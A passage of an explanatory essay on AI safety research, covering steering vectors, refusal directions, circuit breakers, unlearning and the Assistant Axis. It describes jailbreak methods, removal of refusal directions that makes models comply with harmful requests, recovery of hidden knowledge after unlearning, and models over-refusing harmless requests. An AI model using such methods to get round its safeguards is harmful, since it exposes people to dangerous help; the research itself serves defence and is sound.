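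An average can hide such reversals. Suppose that adding a vector for power-seeking raises the logit of the power-seeking answer by 1 and the logit of answer A by 2. If the power-seeking answer is A, propensity rises by 1 + 2 = 3. If it is B, the other answer gets the extra 2, so propensity changes by 1 − 2 = −1.

| Question | Power-seeking answer | Propensity before | Propensity after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
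| 1 | A | −1 | 2 | +3 |
| 2 | A | −2 | 1 | +3 |
| 3 | B | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | B | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.5 | 0.5 | +1 |

The vector raised the model's average propensity for power-seeking from negative to positive, but it made the model less inclined towards power on half of the questions. On the other half, two thirds of its effect came from a bias towards the answer labelled A. Reporting only the average would therefore make the vector look more successful than it was.

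Tan and colleagues also made vectors with an ordinary prompt and then applied them after adding a sentence such as "You believe you are being watched by humans" to the user's message or the system prompt. Vectors that worked well with the original prompt mostly worked with the new ones too. The datasets' steerability before and after the change had a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, where 1 would mean that the datasets kept the same order. On average, though, the vectors worked less well with the new prompts.

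The steering vectors transferred best between prompts under which the unsteered model already behaved similarly, although the relationship was weak. This is still a drawback, because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it wouldn't otherwise show.

### Predicting which vectors will work

Datasets that were easy to steer in Llama also tended to be easy to steer in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Because the models differ in size, design and training, the success of steering seems to depend in large part on the disposition and the examples used to capture it. This suggests that researchers could identify a vector that steers poorly by examining the activations used to compute it.

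In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) did this for 36 datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat. He found that a steering vector is more reliable when the differences it averages point in similar directions. Suppose two training pairs give the differences (2,1) and (2,−1). Their average is (2,0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with it, where 1 would mean the same direction. If the differences are instead (2,6) and (2,−6), the average is still (2,0), but the cosine similarity is only 0.32, so the same steering vector describes neither pair well.

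Braun also found that steering is more reliable when the positive and negative activations are well separated along the steering vector. He suggests that steering fails when no single direction captures the disposition well. Different types of training prompts produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well and tended to succeed on the same datasets. If steering works poorly for a disposition, changing the prompt format is therefore unlikely to fix it.

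A larger study reached a similar result with newer models. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, divided the squared length of the steering vector by the total spread of the two groups of activations around their averages:

signal-to-noise ratio = |v|² / (spread of positives + spread of negatives)

Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so it accounts for a bit more than half of the variation. Controlling for the dataset or the layer hardly changed the correlation. In artificial activations constructed with a known concept direction, the ratio was high mainly when the calculated vector was close to that direction.

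Bhattarai and Alhanai caution that they have found a correlation, and that a third factor might produce both good separation and good steering. Their measure of steerability is also an average over questions. A high ratio is therefore a reason to expect the vector to work on average, but an operator can't use it to predict which inputs the vector will steer in the wrong direction.

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) predict the outcome of individual steering attempts. They steered three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters towards 150 concepts, from the use of emojis to the persona of a caring peer, and collected 1.4 million responses. Another language model classified each response as steered too little (the concept was missing), successful, or steered too much (it no longer answered the prompt coherently). Averaged over all the strengths they tried, the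 success rate was only 10.7 to 23.2%, depending on the model and the type of vector. The success rate rose and then fell as the strength increased, and the best strength varied greatly between concepts.

Their classifier compares the model's activations with and without the vector over the first few tokens of a response. For concepts it had not seen in training, it scored about 0.7 out of 1 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights the three classes equally. It recognised excessive steering best and often mistook successes for too little steering. Even so, by using the classifier to try the most promising strengths first, Fan and colleagues found a successful one nearly as often as an exhaustive search did, while generating about 11% as much text.

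Predicting whether a concept will appear in the steered text helps an operator who wants a particular response and can try several times. It helps less when a vector is meant as a safeguard, because the prediction is only about whether the concept appears, and a safeguard has to work on prompts that nobody has tried.

### The parts of a vector that reverse behaviour

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, offer a geometric explanation of anti-steering. They choose a word that signals the intended behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and define a loss that falls as this word becomes a more probable start to the response:

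loss = −log p(target word)

They then measure how sharply the loss curves when the steering vector changes slightly in different directions. A tiny change along a "sharp" direction has a large effect that varies erratically between inputs, while a change along a "flat" direction has a small but consistent effect. A vector made by contrastive activation addition has components in both kinds of direction. Azizi and colleagues attribute much of its unwanted effect to the sharp component, which makes up only 1 to 5% of the vector's squared length.

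The tests covered three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with four behaviours and three layers per model. Across these 36 conditions, steering along the sharp part alone gave the wrong result on 53 to 100% of inputs, but random directions also gave the wrong result on 60 to 86% of inputs in most conditions. The sharp part's error rate was 86% or lower in 19 conditions. It was above 86% in the other 17, including all three layers for refusal in Llama, where steering gave the wrong result on every input.

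The flat part did much better. It had the lowest rate of wrong results in 11 of 12 combinations of model and behaviour, and for positive sentiment in Qwen it had none in 1,000 trials. However, it is too weak to have much effect on longer responses, so for practical use Azizi and colleagues keep the whole vector and subtract only the sharp part:

v(cleaned) = v − the component of v in the 15 sharpest directions

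The cleaned vector beat the original in all 25 tests on generated text. In Qwen, a vector meant to strengthen refusal of harmful requests had cut the refusal rate from 78% to between 36 and 44%. After cleaning, it raised the rate to between 88 and 98%. The cleaned vectors for honest disagreement with users' misconceptions often still reduced honesty, but by less than the originals. Reversing the sign of a vector that had the opposite of its intended effect was usually less effective than cleaning it.

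### Fixed strengths and ordinary prompts

In most of these experiments, researchers can choose a steering strength that suits the test. A company that steers a model in a product would have to use one fixed strength. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore use separate data to choose one strength for each method, then keep it fixed while changing the prompts, for instance by adding a role for the model to play or encoding the text.

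Even on ordinary prompts, the results depended heavily on the method. On questions about hallucination, contrastive activation addition raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 58% to 84%, while a vector based on principal components lowered it to 28%. Adding a role prompt reduced the benchmark's control score for contrastive activation addition from 0.78 to 0.67; the unsteered model scored 0.59 on ordinary prompts. On Qwen2.5-7B, where the vector had little effect to begin with, adding the role prompt made almost no difference. Ding and colleagues conclude that many methods produce a shift that depends on the prompt instead of a stable change inside the model. Some methods also reduce the model's general abilities.

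An operator could also just ask the model for different behaviour. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and with finetuning, which is further training on examples of the desired behaviour. It tested how well each method brought 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into the responses of Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A language model gave each response three grades from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these grades, so it is zero if any grade is zero.

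In Wu and colleagues' comparison of steering methods, prompting ranked first and finetuning second. Only one method that edits activations was competitive with these two. That method, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns its direction from labelled examples. The difference of means was among the best methods for detecting a concept but was well behind the best methods for steering. Zou and colleagues had found the same gap between detecting and steering. The ranking dates from early 2025 and covers two small models, so newer steering methods may have overtaken prompting.

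It also seems to conflict with the TruthfulQA result, where asking for truthful answers did nothing and a contrast vector helped a great deal. But the tasks are very different. Any competent model can mention a bridge when told to, but an instruction to be truthful doesn't identify which of the model's answers are wrong. The contrast vector came from a pair of prompts, so steering used a difference that the prompts had produced in the model's activations, even though the truthful prompt alone had not improved the answers.

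### Whether a disposition that flips can be a motive

Suppose the waiter from earlier recommends the most expensive dish when it is on the left-hand page of the menu and the cheapest when it is on the right. Nobody would say he wants a large bill, because his choice between the expensive dish and the cheap one depends on their position on the menu.

The vectors in Tan and colleagues' worst datasets change several tendencies at once. If a power-seeking vector makes a model choose the power-seeking answer when it is labelled A and avoid it when it is labelled B, the vector has not given the model a desire for power, and power-seeking may not be the largest tendency it changed.

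Anti-steering shows only that adding a particular vector didn't change a motive, not that language models have no motives. The model could still have a stable disposition that the vector fails to capture, which could happen if, as Braun suggests, some dispositions don't lie along a straight line.

The evidence partly supports the view that these faults come from how the vectors are built, and that better-built vectors flip less. Well-separated training data predicts better steering, and flat directions gave wrong results less often than ordinary vectors in nearly every combination that Azizi and colleagues tried. But the vectors that flip least are too weak for general use. The cleaned vectors are strong enough, but the advantage Azizi and colleagues show for them is in the quality of generated text. Cleaning barely changes their effect on the first word.

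Even if a steering vector never had the opposite of its intended effect on such tests, the results would show only that it produces a dependable disposition. In the sentiment experiment, steering succeeded if it made the model more likely to begin with a word like "Great" than with its opposite, and a model can do this without caring about anything.

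## Refusal directions and circuit breakers

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for harmful help, such as instructions for building a weapon. Refusal is easy to measure because models tend to use stock phrases like "Sorry, I cannot". In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in activation space largely controls it. Removing the direction makes models comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes them refuse harmless ones.

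If refusal lies along one direction, engineers should be able to strengthen or weaken it on its own. But a model that stops refusing might no longer detect that a request is harmful, or it might detect the harm and help anyway.

### Judging harm and refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for separate representations of harmfulness and refusal in three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2). Chat software adds a few formatting tokens after the user's instruction to mark where it ends and where the reply should begin. The researchers compared activations at the last token of the instruction and at the last formatting token. Attention can bring information from the whole instruction to either position, but the formatting tokens still affect refusal. When the researchers left them out, the refusal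 rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 96% to 59% in Llama 3, from 98% to 81% in Qwen 2 and from 100% to 85% in Llama 2.

To find out what each position represents, they used the models' mistakes. As long as a model refuses every harmful request and accepts every harmless one, nobody can tell whether an activation tracks harm or refusal, because the two always go together. They come apart when the model accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. For each such request, Zhao and colleagues compared the activation h with the average activations for requests that the model had handled correctly:

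s = cos(h, average for refused harmful requests) − cos(h, average for accepted harmless requests)

A positive s means h is closer to the refused harmful requests. At the last token of the instruction, s was mostly positive for harmful requests that the model accepted and mostly negative for harmless ones that it refused, so the activation there tracked harm. At the last formatting token, the signs were reversed, so the activation there tracked refusal.

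Zhao and colleagues then made a steering vector at each position by the usual difference of means. In Llama 3, at their best layers, the harm vector made the model refuse 94% of harmless requests and the refusal vector made it refuse 100%. The harm vector was much less effective in the other two models. The two vectors are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2.

Both vectors can produce refusals, so an ordinary prompt can't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, the right answer is "No". A vector that makes the model represent the request as harmful should change the answer to "Certainly", while one that only makes refusal more likely should leave it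 as "No".

The two vectors did have different effects. Adding the harm vector changed "No" to "Certainly" for harmless requests, and subtracting it changed "Certainly" to "No" for harmful ones. Adding the refusal vector generally did not change the "No", and subtracting it did not make the model call harmful requests harmless. However, subtracting the refusal vector tended to produce "Certainly" for harmless requests, which suggests that the vector partly controls whether a reply sounds negative or positive, whatever the question. Zhao and colleagues likewise think it mainly encodes surface cues.

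The maze experiments had no comparable test, in which a changed belief and a changed disposition lead to opposite answers. Belief here means only a state that affects both whether the model refuses and how it answers a question about harm. This state is only partly separable from refusal. An edit to refusal can leave the judgement of harm unchanged, but an edit to the judgement also changes whether the model refuses, at least in Llama 3. One would expect this if refusal partly depends on the judgement.

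Results from attacks on the models are consistent with this. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a harmful request past a model's refusal training. Rewording the request persuasively sometimes led the model to classify it as harmless. Other jailbreaks, such as strings of characters found by automated search, weakened the refusal signal, but in some cases the model still classified the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues also finetuned the models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models then began to comply with new harmful requests, but their harm scores hardly changed. The refusal representation also hardly changed, which is puzzling if it controls refusal. Finetuning may have changed how the model turns its internal states into words.

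A model that registers the harm and helps anyway may have lost its motive to prevent harm, or it may never have had one. Refusing whenever an input looks harmful is a disposition, which a model can have without that motive. A model with the motive would also use other means when it could not refuse, such as giving a useless answer or warning someone. In their refusal tests, Zhao and colleagues counted stock phrases, which can't show whether a model does any of this.

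Zhao and colleagues used this separation to build a filter that reads the harm score before the model starts to reply. On persuasive jailbreaks that had succeeded against Qwen 2, the filter flagged 75% as harmful, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify unsafe text, flagged 18%. Llama Guard did better on jailbreaks that place the request in a template, flagging 91% compared with the filter's 54%.

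### More than one way to refuse

The usual way of finding the refusal direction is to compare harmful prompts with harmless ones. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by their effects instead. They started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent to meet three conditions:

- With the direction removed, the model answers harmful requests.
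- With the direction added, it refuses harmless ones.
- With the direction removed, its answers to harmless requests stay as they were.

In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, the optimised directions controlled refusal about as well as the standard ones or better, and had fewer side effects. Removing the standard direction from Gemma 2 9B lowered its TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the optimised one lowered it to 56.7. Across seven models, removing the optimised direction lowered the score about 40% less than removing the standard one. Some of the apparent connection between refusal and truthfulness therefore came from how researchers had built the standard direction.

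Wollschläger and colleagues also found that whole regions of directions, called cones, control refusal. For example, (1,0), (0,1) and all their mixtures with non-negative weights, such as (0.6, 0.8), form a two-dimensional cone that fills a quarter of the plane. In every model tested, they found refusal cones with up to five dimensions, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew. Larger models supported cones with more dimensions.

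A five-dimensional cone does not necessarily mean five separate mechanisms, because directions at right angles can still affect each other in later layers. Suppose a later layer adds the first coordinate to the second whenever the first is positive. The activation (2,1) then becomes (2,3). If we remove the first direction beforehand, the activation is (0,1) and the later layer leaves it unchanged. Removing the first direction has therefore also lowered the second coordinate from 3 to 1. Wollschläger and colleagues observed the same effect in real models, where removing one refusal direction made the activations in later layers line up less with another direction at right angles to it.

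They therefore propose a stricter test called representational independence. Two directions are independent if removing either one from the activations doesn't change the activations' cosine similarity with the other at any layer. They added this condition as a term in their search and found several refusal directions that barely affect one another. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions at once made the model comply with more harmful requests, and removing four or more increased compliance further than removing the standard direction did. Removing several standard directions taken from different layers produced no such increase.

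The effects add up, which is good evidence for more than one refusal mechanism, though how many is unclear. Wollschläger and colleagues trained all the directions towards the same target replies, which they generated with the help of the standard direction. They acknowledge that this may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms, and that models may have refusal mechanisms outside the cones.

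Models may also refuse for different reasons, such as the request being dangerous, the model lacking the necessary information, or the request assuming that the model has a body. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and several were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety and content policy were more alike. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that refusal directions are similar across different kinds of harm, while the directions for harm itself vary more.

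Although the 11 directions differ, adding any of them had nearly the same effect. As the strength increased, the model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy, asked for missing details or changed the subject.

When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, the model almost stopped refusing on safety grounds, but it still declined about 30 to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond its abilities. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusal broadly. Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break an activation down into many features, only a few of them active at once. They found a core of features shared by many kinds of refusal and a long tail of features specific to particular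 kinds. *EmoRSS* (2026), a method for reducing needless refusals of emotional messages, selects the sparse autoencoder features that line up best with the refusal direction and treats the space they span as the model's representation of refusal.

Refusal therefore seems to have a single control when vectors are added, but at least two components when they are removed. Joad and colleagues' results are also discouraging for engineers who want a model to refuse more weapons requests without refusing more harmless questions, since none of the 11 directions had that effect when added.

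### Training harmful processing to lead elsewhere

Refusal training gives a model internal states that lead to a refusal, but once an attacker gets past them, the states that lead to harmful text are still available. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) address this weakness with representation rerouting, which trains the model so that its processing of harmful text no longer reaches those states. They call the method a circuit breaker because it interrupts the model while it is producing the harmful text.

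Training needs a circuit-breaker set, which contains text that puts the model into the states to be disrupted, and a retain set, which contains text on which the model should behave as before. If the model already refuses well, a harmful request would put it into a refusal state instead, so Zou and colleagues delete the requests from the circuit-breaker set and keep only the harmful responses. Their retain set includes ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound dangerous. For Llama 3, they added examples of proper refusals so that the model would not lose its existing safeguard.

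The procedure compares two copies of the model:

1. Freeze one copy, and attach small trainable matrices to the other.
2. Draw examples from both datasets and run both copies on them.
3. Record the activations at chosen layers, which for Llama 3 were layers 10 and 20.
4. Compute a loss for each dataset, and adjust the trainable matrices to reduce the weighted sum.
5. Repeat for T steps.

For the circuit-breaker set, the loss depends on the angle between the two copies' activations:

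rerouting loss = ReLU(cos(original, new))

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the original activation is (3,4). If the new activation is (4,3), the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, and the loss is high. If it is (−4,3), the two are at right angles and the loss is zero. The loss is also zero for (−3,−4), where the cosine is −1, so pushing the activations past a right angle doesn't reduce the loss further.

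For the retain set, the loss is the distance between the two activations:

retain loss = |original − new|

If the original is (3,4) and the new activation is (3,5), the loss is 1. The total loss at step t is a weighted sum, and the weights change as training goes on:

total loss = α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α(t/2T) × retain loss

With α = 10, the weights start at about 10 for rerouting and 0 for retaining. Halfway through training, they are 7.5 and 2.5, and at the end both are 5. Training therefore focuses first on disrupting the harmful states, then increasingly on protecting everything else.

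The small trainable matrices form a low-rank adapter. For a layer's 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix, the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, 1,000 × 10 and 10 × 1,000. This reduces the numbers to train from a million to 20,000 and restricts the change to ten dimensions. Zou and colleagues had earlier used adapters, trained with a different loss, to weaken power-seeking in text games.

Representation rerouting therefore changes the model's weights during training, and only its effect appears at run time. The safeguard stays in the model wherever someone installs it and needs no extra computation. When Zou and colleagues gave a rerouted Llama 3 the opening of a harmful reply, its activations began to diverge sharply from the original model's at layer 10, before it had written a word of its own.

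### The results from 2024

Zou and colleagues tested two open models on harmful requests, both as written and under nine kinds of attack. The attack figures below are the percentage of requests the model complied with. The average covers all ten conditions.

| Test | Llama-3-8B, original | Llama-3-8B, rerouted | Mistral-7B, original | Mistral-7B, rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average compliance (%) | 38.1 | 3.8 | 76.7 | 9.8 |
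| No attack (%) | 12.4 | 1.2 | 57.8 | 4.9 |
| Harmful reply already begun (%) | 84.9 | 3.3 | 95.0 | 4.9 |
| Refusal vectors altered (%) | 91.2 | 8.7 | 73.7 | 6.2 |
| Prompts rewritten by another model (%) | 18.7 | 7.5 | 69.5 | 23.3 |
| Conversation score (out of 10) | 8.05 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 7.53 |
| Knowledge and reasoning score | 68.8 | 68.3 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| Harmless requests refused (%) | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 3.4 |

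Average compliance fell by about 90% in Llama and 87% in Mistral, while capability scores barely changed. A Mistral model trained against one specific attack did worse on both measures, with average compliance of 31.7% and a conversation score of 6.00. However, rerouting made Llama refuse nearly three times as many harmless requests as before. The rerouted Mistral also still complied with almost a quarter of harmful requests when another model rewrote the prompts, which was above its average.

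The most informative attack here altered refusal vectors, the internal directions associated with refusal. It made the original Llama comply with 91.2% of harmful requests, but the rerouted Llama complied with only 8.7%, so the rerouted model's safety no longer depended mainly on the refusal direction. However, an attacker who knew about the rerouting could target that instead of refusal.

Zou and colleagues also tested rerouting on agents, which are models that act through software tools. They wrote 100 requests for harmful actions in areas such as fraud and harassment, and in one condition forced the model to begin its reply with a call to the relevant tool. In that condition, rerouting reduced compliance by 83 to 84% compared with the baselines, and the model used tools for ordinary tasks about as well as before. In a model that also takes images as input, rerouting cut compliance by 84%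 when the attacker had altered the image to provoke a harmful answer.

These figures are all from 2024, for models that are small by today's standards, and the protection was weaker in later tests. Zou and colleagues themselves limit their claims to conversations with a single exchange.

To see how far the effect spreads, the researchers divided the training data into six categories of harm and trained a separate model on each. Each model was well protected against the category it had trained on. Its protection against other categories depended on how similar they were to its training data, and training on a broad category such as illegal activities gave wider protection than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime. This pattern looks more like a set of blocked topics than a general aversion to harm, which would not depend on having seen similar examples in training.

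Zou and colleagues suggest that the method could also reduce power-seeking or dishonesty if the contents of the circuit-breaker set were changed. They did not test this, and it would probably be harder than blocking harmful text. A harmful recipe is harmful wherever it appears, so one can collect examples. But an agent may seek power through steps that look innocent individually, such as asking for a larger budget, and rerouting those steps would also disrupt ordinary work.

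### A breaker compared with a tripwire

Zou and colleagues say they aim to reduce "intrinsic model hazards", meaning a model's ability to produce harmful outputs. In Bostrom's terms, this describes capability control, although they present the method as an improvement in alignment. The losses also fit capability control, because they penalise the model for processing harmful text as it used to and contain no term for what it should pursue instead.

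Of Bostrom's methods, the tripwire looks most like a circuit breaker, since both act once the system has started to do something dangerous. But a tripwire detects a violation and shuts the system down, while a rerouted model has no detector and does not report anything. Its processing is diverted, and its text tends to become incoherent or turn into a refusal.

Zou and colleagues also built a version that uses a harmfulness probe, a small classifier trained to recognise harmful processing from the model's activations. The probe checks every token of the reply, and if it flags one, the software stops the model and substitutes a refusal. Across five tests, the better of two probes reduced average compliance from 32.6% to 6.8% in Llama and from 80.6% to 14.3% in Mistral. Rerouting reduced it to 3.1% and 11.2% respectively. The attackers didn't know about the probe or try to evade it, so its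 figures may be too favourable. An operator could use the probe and rerouting together.

The probe only interrupts the model's output, without changing its abilities or dispositions. Rerouting changes the model itself, so it is more like stunting, Bostrom's term for restricting a system's faculties or its information. The strength of the comparison depends on whether a rerouted model has lost anything or just can't access it in the usual way.

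### Hidden and removed knowledge

Researchers have studied this problem mostly in unlearning, which is training that tries to make a model lose certain knowledge and keep the rest. Representation rerouting grew out of an unlearning method called RMU. Li and colleagues introduced RMU in 2024 together with *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that serve as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. RMU trains the model so that its activations on hazardous text move towards a random direction:

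RMU loss = |new − α × random vector|

The constant α is large, so the target is much longer than a normal activation. A second loss keeps activations on other text unchanged, as in rerouting. Zou and colleagues found that training did not converge when they tried RMU's loss for circuit breaking, and that the cosine loss was more stable.

Shone and Dunlap reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026) that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. They examined publicly available models that other people had trained to forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP. According to Infobae's news article on the study, *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), there were 23 such models and 1,987 questions. The models' accuracy on the standard test had dropped towards chance.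 Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the original model had got right.

The knowledge was hidden in two ways. In the models that did best on the standard test, certain neurons became 20 to 100 times more active on text about cybersecurity, but not on other text. This added noise that disrupted the calculation of the answer. In some of these models, Shone and Dunlap recovered the lost answers by restoring a small group of neurons to their earlier state, while restoring random neurons had almost no effect. With other methods, the model seemed to compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end. The study did not test whether any of the 23 models could help someone carry out an attack, so the 14 that still rank the right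 answers first are not necessarily dangerous.

This bears on rerouting only indirectly, because rerouting has a different purpose. An unlearning method fails if the facts are still in the model. Zou and colleagues wanted the model to stop producing harmful text, so they measured whether it complied with harmful requests. A rerouted model could meet their standard with all its knowledge intact, as long as nobody could extract it.

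Rerouting may still work by disruption too. Like RMU, it moves activations away from their usual values on one kind of text and preserves them on the rest. Zou and colleagues also found that activations often became much larger after the circuit breaker took effect, although their loss concerns only the angle. This growth resembles the overactive neurons that Shone and Dunlap describe, but it does not prove that the mechanism is the same.

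*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence, using a behavioural test to distinguish concealment from erasure. If a prompt, password or trigger can bring the ability back without changing the weights, the model was concealing it. Circuit breaking is concealment by this test, and the knowledge can also be read from the model's internal states. The unlearning methods RMU and NPO count as erasure, although light finetuning can restore some of what they remove.

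The two studies disagree about NPO, which Infobae lists among the methods that let a model work out the answer and then suppress it. Their tests differ, so a model could pass one and fail the other. For example, a model may not reveal the knowledge in conversation under any prompt, yet still assign the highest probability to the right answer among four options. The studies do not conflict on circuit breaking, where the evidence points to knowledge that is blocked but still present.

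*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an edit to the late layers of Qwen3.5-4B that reduced successful hazardous requests by 91.4%. The model's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity fell only from 49.32% to 48.01%. The edit mostly made the model refuse rather than removing its knowledge, so someone who had already narrowed a problem down to a few options could still ask the model to pick the right one.

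Other work on unlearning gives similar reasons for caution. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study in which information that seemed forgotten on standard tests reappeared when researchers changed the questions or prompted the model strategically. According to *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), Doshi and Stickland found in 2024 that finetuning a model on unrelated data can also restore what unlearning removed. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) sets the strictest standard, under which a model has forgotten something if it is equivalent to one retrained without the relevant data. No existing method reliably meets this standard.

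Deeb and Roger designed a test of whether facts have been removed from a model's weights or only suppressed. They give an attacker some of the facts that the model was supposed to lose, and the attacker uses these to try to recover others of the same kind. They choose facts that can't be guessed from one another, so any that the attacker recovers must still have been in the weights.

By these standards, rerouting is a poor match for stunting, at least where stunting means withholding information. Keeping the information out of the training data is a closer match. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find harmful material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained models from scratch without it. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to chance, while the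 models kept their useful capabilities. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Anthropic describes a compromise in which training confines dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses) to modules that an operator can switch on or off.

These modules would be separate by design, but they would contain knowledge, so switching one off would leave the model's dispositions unchanged. Even for knowledge, a clean division may not always be possible. The edit that barely reduced Qwen's hazardous knowledge reduced it substantially in some settings, such as in Granite-4.2-3B, but it also reduced the model's general knowledge. Anthropic has not yet tried its modular method on the largest models, and it warns that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them.

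## The Assistant Axis: keeping a model in its usual character

The edits described so far mostly tried to change one disposition at a time, such as honesty, power-seeking or refusal. A chat model also has a usual character, the helpful assistant its developers trained it to play, and many of its dispositions may depend on whether it stays in that character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in activation space that measures whether a model is in its usual character, and then used that direction to keep models in it.

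The study, published in January 2026, used three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. None was a frontier model at the time, and none reasoned step by step before answering.

### A map of 275 roles

The study began with a list of 275 characters, from editor and gamer to oracle and ghost. For each one, Lu and colleagues had a language model write five system prompts, which are standing instructions such as "You are a programmer". They also prepared 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, for instance "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" They then computed a vector for each role:

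1. Combine every system prompt with every question, which gives 1,200 responses per role.
2. Have another language model grade how fully each response plays the role, and discard those that don't play it.
3. Average the middle-layer residual stream over all the tokens of the remaining responses.

Sometimes a model played a role but still mentioned being an AI. The researchers computed separate vectors for these responses, so each model had between 377 and 463 vectors. They also recorded the model's activations when it answered the same questions without playing a role.

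In a principal component analysis of the role vectors, 4 components covered 70% of the variance in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama, so the hundreds of characters differ mostly in relatively few ways. Lu and colleagues call the space formed by these components "persona space". It accounts for only 19 to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats, and the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the text.

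The first component was much the same in all three models. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant lie towards one end, and ghosts, bards and bohemians towards the other. The model's default activation is almost at the consultant end of this component but nearer the middle of the next nine. Characters inside these models therefore seem to differ mainly in how much they resemble the Assistant.

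To measure this resemblance directly, the researchers defined the Assistant Axis as a difference of means:

Assistant Axis = average default activation − average of the role vectors

The second average includes only fully played roles. The axis has a cosine similarity of more than 0.71 with the first component at the middle layer. Lu and colleagues recommend the difference of means because the first component may not have the same meaning in another model.

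### Pushing a model away from the Assistant and back

An unsteered model that plays a lawyer or a debugger usually still describes itself as an AI. Lu and colleagues steered models in 50 such roles away from the Assistant by subtracting a multiple of the axis at every token. Without steering, Qwen in the role of an economist named the laboratory that developed it when asked where it came from. With moderate steering, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Gemma tended to give itself nonhuman names, while Llama gave itself human and nonhuman names about equally often. Under very strong steering, Llama and Gemma both began to write mystical, poetic prose.

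Steering towards the Assistant was more useful, because it made the models less vulnerable to jailbreaks that tell them to play a character who would help with a harmful request. On a sample of 1,100 of these jailbreaks, the three models gave harmful answers 65 to 89% of the time without steering, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% when they received the same questions without the character. Adding the axis reduced the jailbreaks' success rate significantly. The models refused a little more often in some cases, but mostly they gave harmless answers. For example, when Llama was told to play an eco-extremist, it suggested vandalism and cyberattacks against a business without steering, and a boycott with it.

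The axis also affects models that were never trained to be assistants. Base models, which have only been pre-trained, continue a text instead of following instructions, so Lu and colleagues gave the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B openings such as "My job is to" and added the axis from the chat versions. The models wrote more about being therapists and consultants and less about religious callings, and they more often described themselves as kind or friendly. Much of the Assistant's character seems to come from helpful people in the pre-training text, and its association with AI seems to come later.

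In a second comparison, the first principal components of Gemma's base and chat versions had a cosine similarity of 0.93. This is less informative than it looks because both models were processing the same responses, which the chat version had written.

### Drift during a conversation

Models can also leave the Assistant role without a jailbreak. Lu and colleagues had three other language models play human users in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems, and the nature of AI. All three target models stayed near the Assistant end in coding conversations but moved well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical ones. The researchers call this movement persona drift. The models were mostly stable in writing conversations, though Gemma drifted somewhat, probably because users asked it for particular creative voices.

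A model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, although the word "drift" suggests a gradual slide. A statistical model given only the content of that message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that response had moved from the previous one. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept models close to the Assistant, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature moved them away.

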